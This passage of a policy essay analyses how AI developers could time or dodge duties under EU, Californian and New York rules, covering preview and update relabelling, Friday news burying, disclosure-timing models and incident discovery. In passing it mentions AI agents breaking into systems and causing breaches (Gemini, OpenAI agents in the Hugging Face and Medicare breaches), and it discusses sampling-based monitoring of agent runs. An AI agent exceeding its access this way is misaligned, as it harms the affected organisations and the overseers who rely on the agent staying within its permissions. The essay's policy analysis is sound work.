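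Analysts can also check whether the timing of an earlier step shifted. The Cato Institute (2021) did this in a study of American drug approvals, which surge in December. If companies had timed their applications to produce the surge, applications should have surged in February for regular reviews or in June for priority reviews. The researchers found no evidence of either surge among drugs with known application dates. They suspected that regulators were rushing to meet internal deadlines.

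For an AI model, the earlier step could be the final round of safety tests. A developer that finished its tests on schedule probably released the model because it was ready. If it cut testing from six weeks to three, it was in a hurry, but perhaps only to beat a competitor. The case for avoidance would be stronger if the developer moved the European launch forward but left the American date alone, or if internal messages discussed the exemption.

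### Previews, updates and internal use

Calling a model a preview does little by itself to help a developer earn money from it before release duties apply, because both California and the EU consider who can use the model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that a model reaches the EU market when it first becomes available there, for instance through an API or a download. Paid access for European customers would normally count, even if the developer calls the model a preview.

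A developer's duties in the EU depend more on its contracts than on whether it calls a release a preview. Suppose a developer gives a preview only to an American company, which builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe. According to Clifford Chance, the Commission would still hold the developer responsible for the model, unless the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded its distribution and use in the EU. With such an exclusion, the American company would usually take on the duties, though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

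A developer can also present a much more capable model as an update. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes responsible for the modified version if the changes use more than about a third of the original training compute. For the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25. The original developer could use twice that much compute for further training and still describe the result as the same model. Clifford Chance notes that the Commission's earlier working documents applied the one-third limit to original developers too.

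OpenAI did not use this route for GPT-5.2, which it describes in its summary as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model. The summary also covers all later releases in the model's lifecycle. Officials can use such statements to check for relabelling by asking for records that show whether a later release came from the same pre-training run.

A rule against relabelling could restore the one-third limit for original developers and apply it to the total compute used in all updates. If each update were counted separately, a developer could make three that each used 20 per cent of the original compute, 60 per cent in total, without reaching the limit. Developers would have to record their training compute, and the rule would still not cover a technique that used little compute but greatly improved a model. Testing each version's capabilities would detect more of these improvements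 but would require more work from developers and officials.

A strict rule could also discourage safety improvements. If any significant change ended a model's exemption, a developer might postpone a safety fix to keep the exemption. Legislators could allow changes made for safety, but developers could then combine a small fix with a large upgrade and call it all a safety update.

None of these rules would apply to a model that its developer never releases. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu says that the duties apply from the start of pre-training once a model qualifies as general-purpose. The Commission also expected developers that were training or planning a model with systemic risk on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. But this expectation covered only models that the developer intended to place on the market, not those kept for research.

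A developer may have a good reason to keep a model internal, especially if safety tests have found a serious problem. In that case, it should also restrict its own staff's use, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused some internal work with Astra. A developer that cites safety as the reason for delaying a release is less credible if its agents use the same model freely across the company. Regular reports on internal use, which Arnold and Llerena favour, would let officials see whether a developer has restricted it.

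### Announcing bad news when few people are watching

Companies have long had a reputation for releasing bad news on Friday afternoons. *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2008) tested whether investors pay less attention on Fridays. The study covered 143,583 quarterly earnings announcements by American companies from 1995 to 2006, 5.7 per cent of them made on a Friday. It measured how far earnings in each differed from analysts' forecasts, then compared the share-price reactions to very good and very bad surprises.

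On Fridays, the immediate reaction was 15 per cent weaker and the delayed reaction 70 per cent stronger. About 60 per cent of the total reaction came late, compared with 40 per cent on other days. Trading volume was also 8 per cent lower. Investors seemed to notice the news eventually, so a Friday announcement would mainly help managers who cared about the short-term share price. An earlier version of the study, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that Friday announcements were 45 per cent more likely to contain a negative surprise.

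Other researchers think this comparison is misleading. *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Vedrashko, 2016) describes a study that first looked only at announcements from Monday to Thursday. Even on those days, companies that sometimes announced on Fridays got weaker reactions than other companies. When the researchers compared Fridays with other weekdays for these companies alone, the Friday effect disappeared for all five types of announcement studied, so the difference came from the companies and not the day.

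The dispute is not fully settled. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, write that the American effect remains after this correction for earnings, but not for other news. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, found the clearest signs of opportunism on Friday evenings. Companies announced their worst earnings then, held fewer conference calls, and were more likely to carry out a major restructuring afterwards. Grouping all Friday announcements together could hide this pattern.

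Data breaches are a closer comparison with AI incidents because the company has to disclose a failure of its own. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) studied breaches that American companies announced between 2008 and 2018 (*Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*). They used The Wall Street Journal to measure how busy the business news was each day. Because a large breach can itself fill the news, they used only the part of this measure that companies could have predicted. Busy days were predictable from the dates when many companies reported quarterly results (Technical University of Munich, *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days*, 2022).

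When predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, companies announced 4.44 per cent more breaches. The increase was larger for severe breaches, those with internal causes, and those that exposed health data or passwords. Companies would most want to hide these breaches, so coincidence is a less likely explanation. Still, the increase is only about four announcements per hundred, so most companies probably did not choose the day this way.

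The benefit to a company could be much larger. In a second test, Foerderer and Schuetz estimated that a breach announcement reduced a company's market value by a median of $347 million on an average news day, but by only $85 million when news pressure was one standard deviation higher.

Low attention can also harm the public. *The Friday Effect* studied health regulators' alerts about newly discovered drug side effects. People shared Friday alerts 34 per cent less on social media, and the alerts appeared in 23 to 66 per cent fewer news articles. The paper estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce drug-related deaths by 22 to 36 per cent. Companies that had lobbied the US regulator were about 50 per cent more likely to have alerts about their drugs come out on a Friday, although this does not prove that they influenced the date.

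The dates of the main AI disclosures in 2026 don't suggest that developers save bad news for Fridays. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach on a Tuesday, Anthropic announced its three breaches on a Thursday, and OpenAI published its misalignment reports on a Wednesday. OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki incident on a Saturday, but Reuters had broken the story the day before. Both breach announcements came in late July, when many companies report earnings. OpenAI made its announcement a day after linking its agents to the breach, so it had little opportunity to pick a date that would draw less attention. Anthropic hasn't published the date it discovered its breaches, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it had more time to choose.

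A company may also say nothing until someone asks, as Google did about Gemini's break-ins. Suppose that exposure by an outsider damages the company *m* times as much as a voluntary announcement, and that the chance of exposure is *q*. Silence has the lower expected cost if:

*q* × *m* < 1

If exposure does a company twice as much damage as disclosing an incident itself, the company does better by staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 per cent. Scanning and whistleblower protection increase that chance (*q*), and penalties for late disclosure increase the relative damage of exposure (*m*). A company that delays publication to protect a victim can still notify the regulator confidentially.

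Foerderer recommended cutting the American disclosure deadline from 30 days to three, according to *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022). If daily news pressure followed a normal distribution and each day were independent, the busiest of the 21 working days in a month would be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, and the busiest of three days about 0.85 above. By this rough estimate, the shorter deadline would remove a little over half of the advantage firms gain by waiting for a busy news day. It would probably remove more in practice, because busy days cluster and a three-day period often contains only quiet ones.

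Chapple and colleagues found no evidence that investors neglect Friday announcements in Australia, where companies must disclose important information continuously. This offers some support for strict disclosure rules, but Australia's market differs from America's in other ways, so the rule may not be the reason.

An authority could also stop developers from choosing the day by publishing non-urgent notices itself at a fixed time, such as every Tuesday morning. The public would then wait up to a week for some of them. The authority also needs weekend staff for urgent confidential notices, because if a developer sends one at 6pm on Friday and nobody reads it until 9am on Monday, the authority loses 63 hours.

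### Early disclosure and fixed notice periods

Some developers have a reason to disclose early. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models a sender who is either good or bad and wants to look good by a deadline. The sender becomes able to release information at a random time, and can then do so immediately or wait. Releasing early suggests the sender is confident, but gives the audience longer to discover the truth. Good senders release as soon as they can, and bad senders tend to release later.

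A simplified example shows how the two pressures balance. Suppose that half of developers are careful and half are careless, and that all of them want to look careful before a parliamentary vote on AI. Each developer has an 80 per cent chance of having its safety report ready early. Otherwise, the report is ready just before the vote. If a careless developer publishes early, outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw before the vote.

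In equilibrium, careful developers publish early 80 per cent of the time and careless ones 64 per cent. The audience can then work out how likely each developer is to be careful:

Early report with no flaw found: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.64 × 0.5) ≈ 71%

Late report: 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.36) ≈ 36%

A careless developer that publishes early has an even chance of ending up with a reputation of 71 per cent or zero, an average of 36 per cent. Waiting would also give it 36 per cent, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. More than a third of the late reports come from careful developers that weren't ready earlier.

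American data analysed by Gratton and colleagues suggest that weak scandals about presidents seeking re-election tend to come out late in the campaign, when voters have little time to check them. They found a similar pattern in American share offerings, where companies whose shares did better in the long run left more time between announcing the offering and the first day of trading.

Better scrutiny does not always lead to earlier disclosure. In the example, if outsiders caught 71 per cent of flaws instead of 50, careless developers would publish early only 40 per cent of the time. A government that funds more outside testing might therefore also need to control the timing.

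A law could require developers to give the regulator a model and its test results a fixed time before release, such as 30 days. Careless developers could then no longer shorten the period of scrutiny by waiting to share them, but careful developers would lose a way to stand out unless they gave more notice than the law required.

The cost of a 30-day notice rule depends on how far ahead a developer already plans its releases. If it normally sets the date six weeks before a launch, the rule would cost it little. If the model is ready when the developer gives notice and would earn $10 million a day, waiting the full 30 days would delay $300 million of revenue. The developer may also fall behind competitors that the rule doesn't cover.

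Some developers would probably file a notice for every model they might release, so that they could launch at any time. Regulators could make notices expire after, say, 60 days, although a developer that delayed a release for safety reasons would then have to file again. Regulators would also need to exempt urgent security fixes, because a 30-day wait could leave users exposed to a known flaw.

### Leaving incidents undiscovered

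When the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer doesn't have to report an incident it never finds. This is true even under New York's reasonable-belief trigger if nobody has read the logs.

Suppose a log review costs $1 million and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a reportable incident. Finding the incident would save the developer $4 million by letting it fix the problem, but reporting it would cost $2 million in legal work and lost business. Before subtracting the cost of the review, the expected gain is 0.20 × ($4 million − $2 million), or $400,000. Without the reporting duty, it would be $800,000. The developer would expect to lose money on the review in either case, but the duty raises the expected loss from $200,000 to $600,000.

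If the law also penalises the developer for incidents it should have found, the review pays for itself only if each missed incident carries an expected penalty of at least $3 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is too low, even if officials catch every case. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover, so a 0.5 per cent chance of the full fine would be enough.

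The public record of the 2026 incidents doesn't show that any developer deliberately avoided looking for problems. OpenAI took about 54 days to discover the Medicare breach, but its monitoring may not have been designed to catch that behaviour. It later reviewed 50 petabytes of data, which is evidence against wilful ignorance, although the review began after the Hugging Face breach had attracted public attention. Stronger signs of avoidance would be alerts that managers switched off, log reviews that the company promised but skipped, or instructions to stop an investigation before it identified the cause.

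A legislature could count the reporting deadline from the day a developer should have known of an incident. In the earlier example, the break-in happened on 2 March and the developer found it on 23 March. If its safety framework had promised weekly log reviews, it should have known by 9 March. A 15-day limit would then have expired on 24 March, the day after the developer found the break-in, while a three-day limit would have expired on 12 March, 11 days before.

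A developer that had missed its deadline could be tempted to stay silent, because the report would prove that it was late. Lower penalties for developers that disclose promptly would reduce this problem. Officials would still have to decide what a reasonable developer would have noticed, and an incident can look obvious in hindsight even if the warning was one of thousands of alerts.

A duty to search for incidents is easier to enforce than a standard based on what a developer should have known, because it specifies what the developer must do. The law could require developers to keep agents' logs for a year, review high-risk alerts within a week, and check a random sample of other runs. An inspector could verify each step even if the developer had found no incidents.

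The cost depends on how much the developer has to read. If it randomly checked 1 per cent of its agents' runs, it would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of 100 runs involved in the same incident (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). It would have only a 1 per cent chance of catching an incident confined to a single run. Raising that to 50 per cent would mean checking half of all runs, which could be very expensive and would expose more of customers' private data to reviewers.
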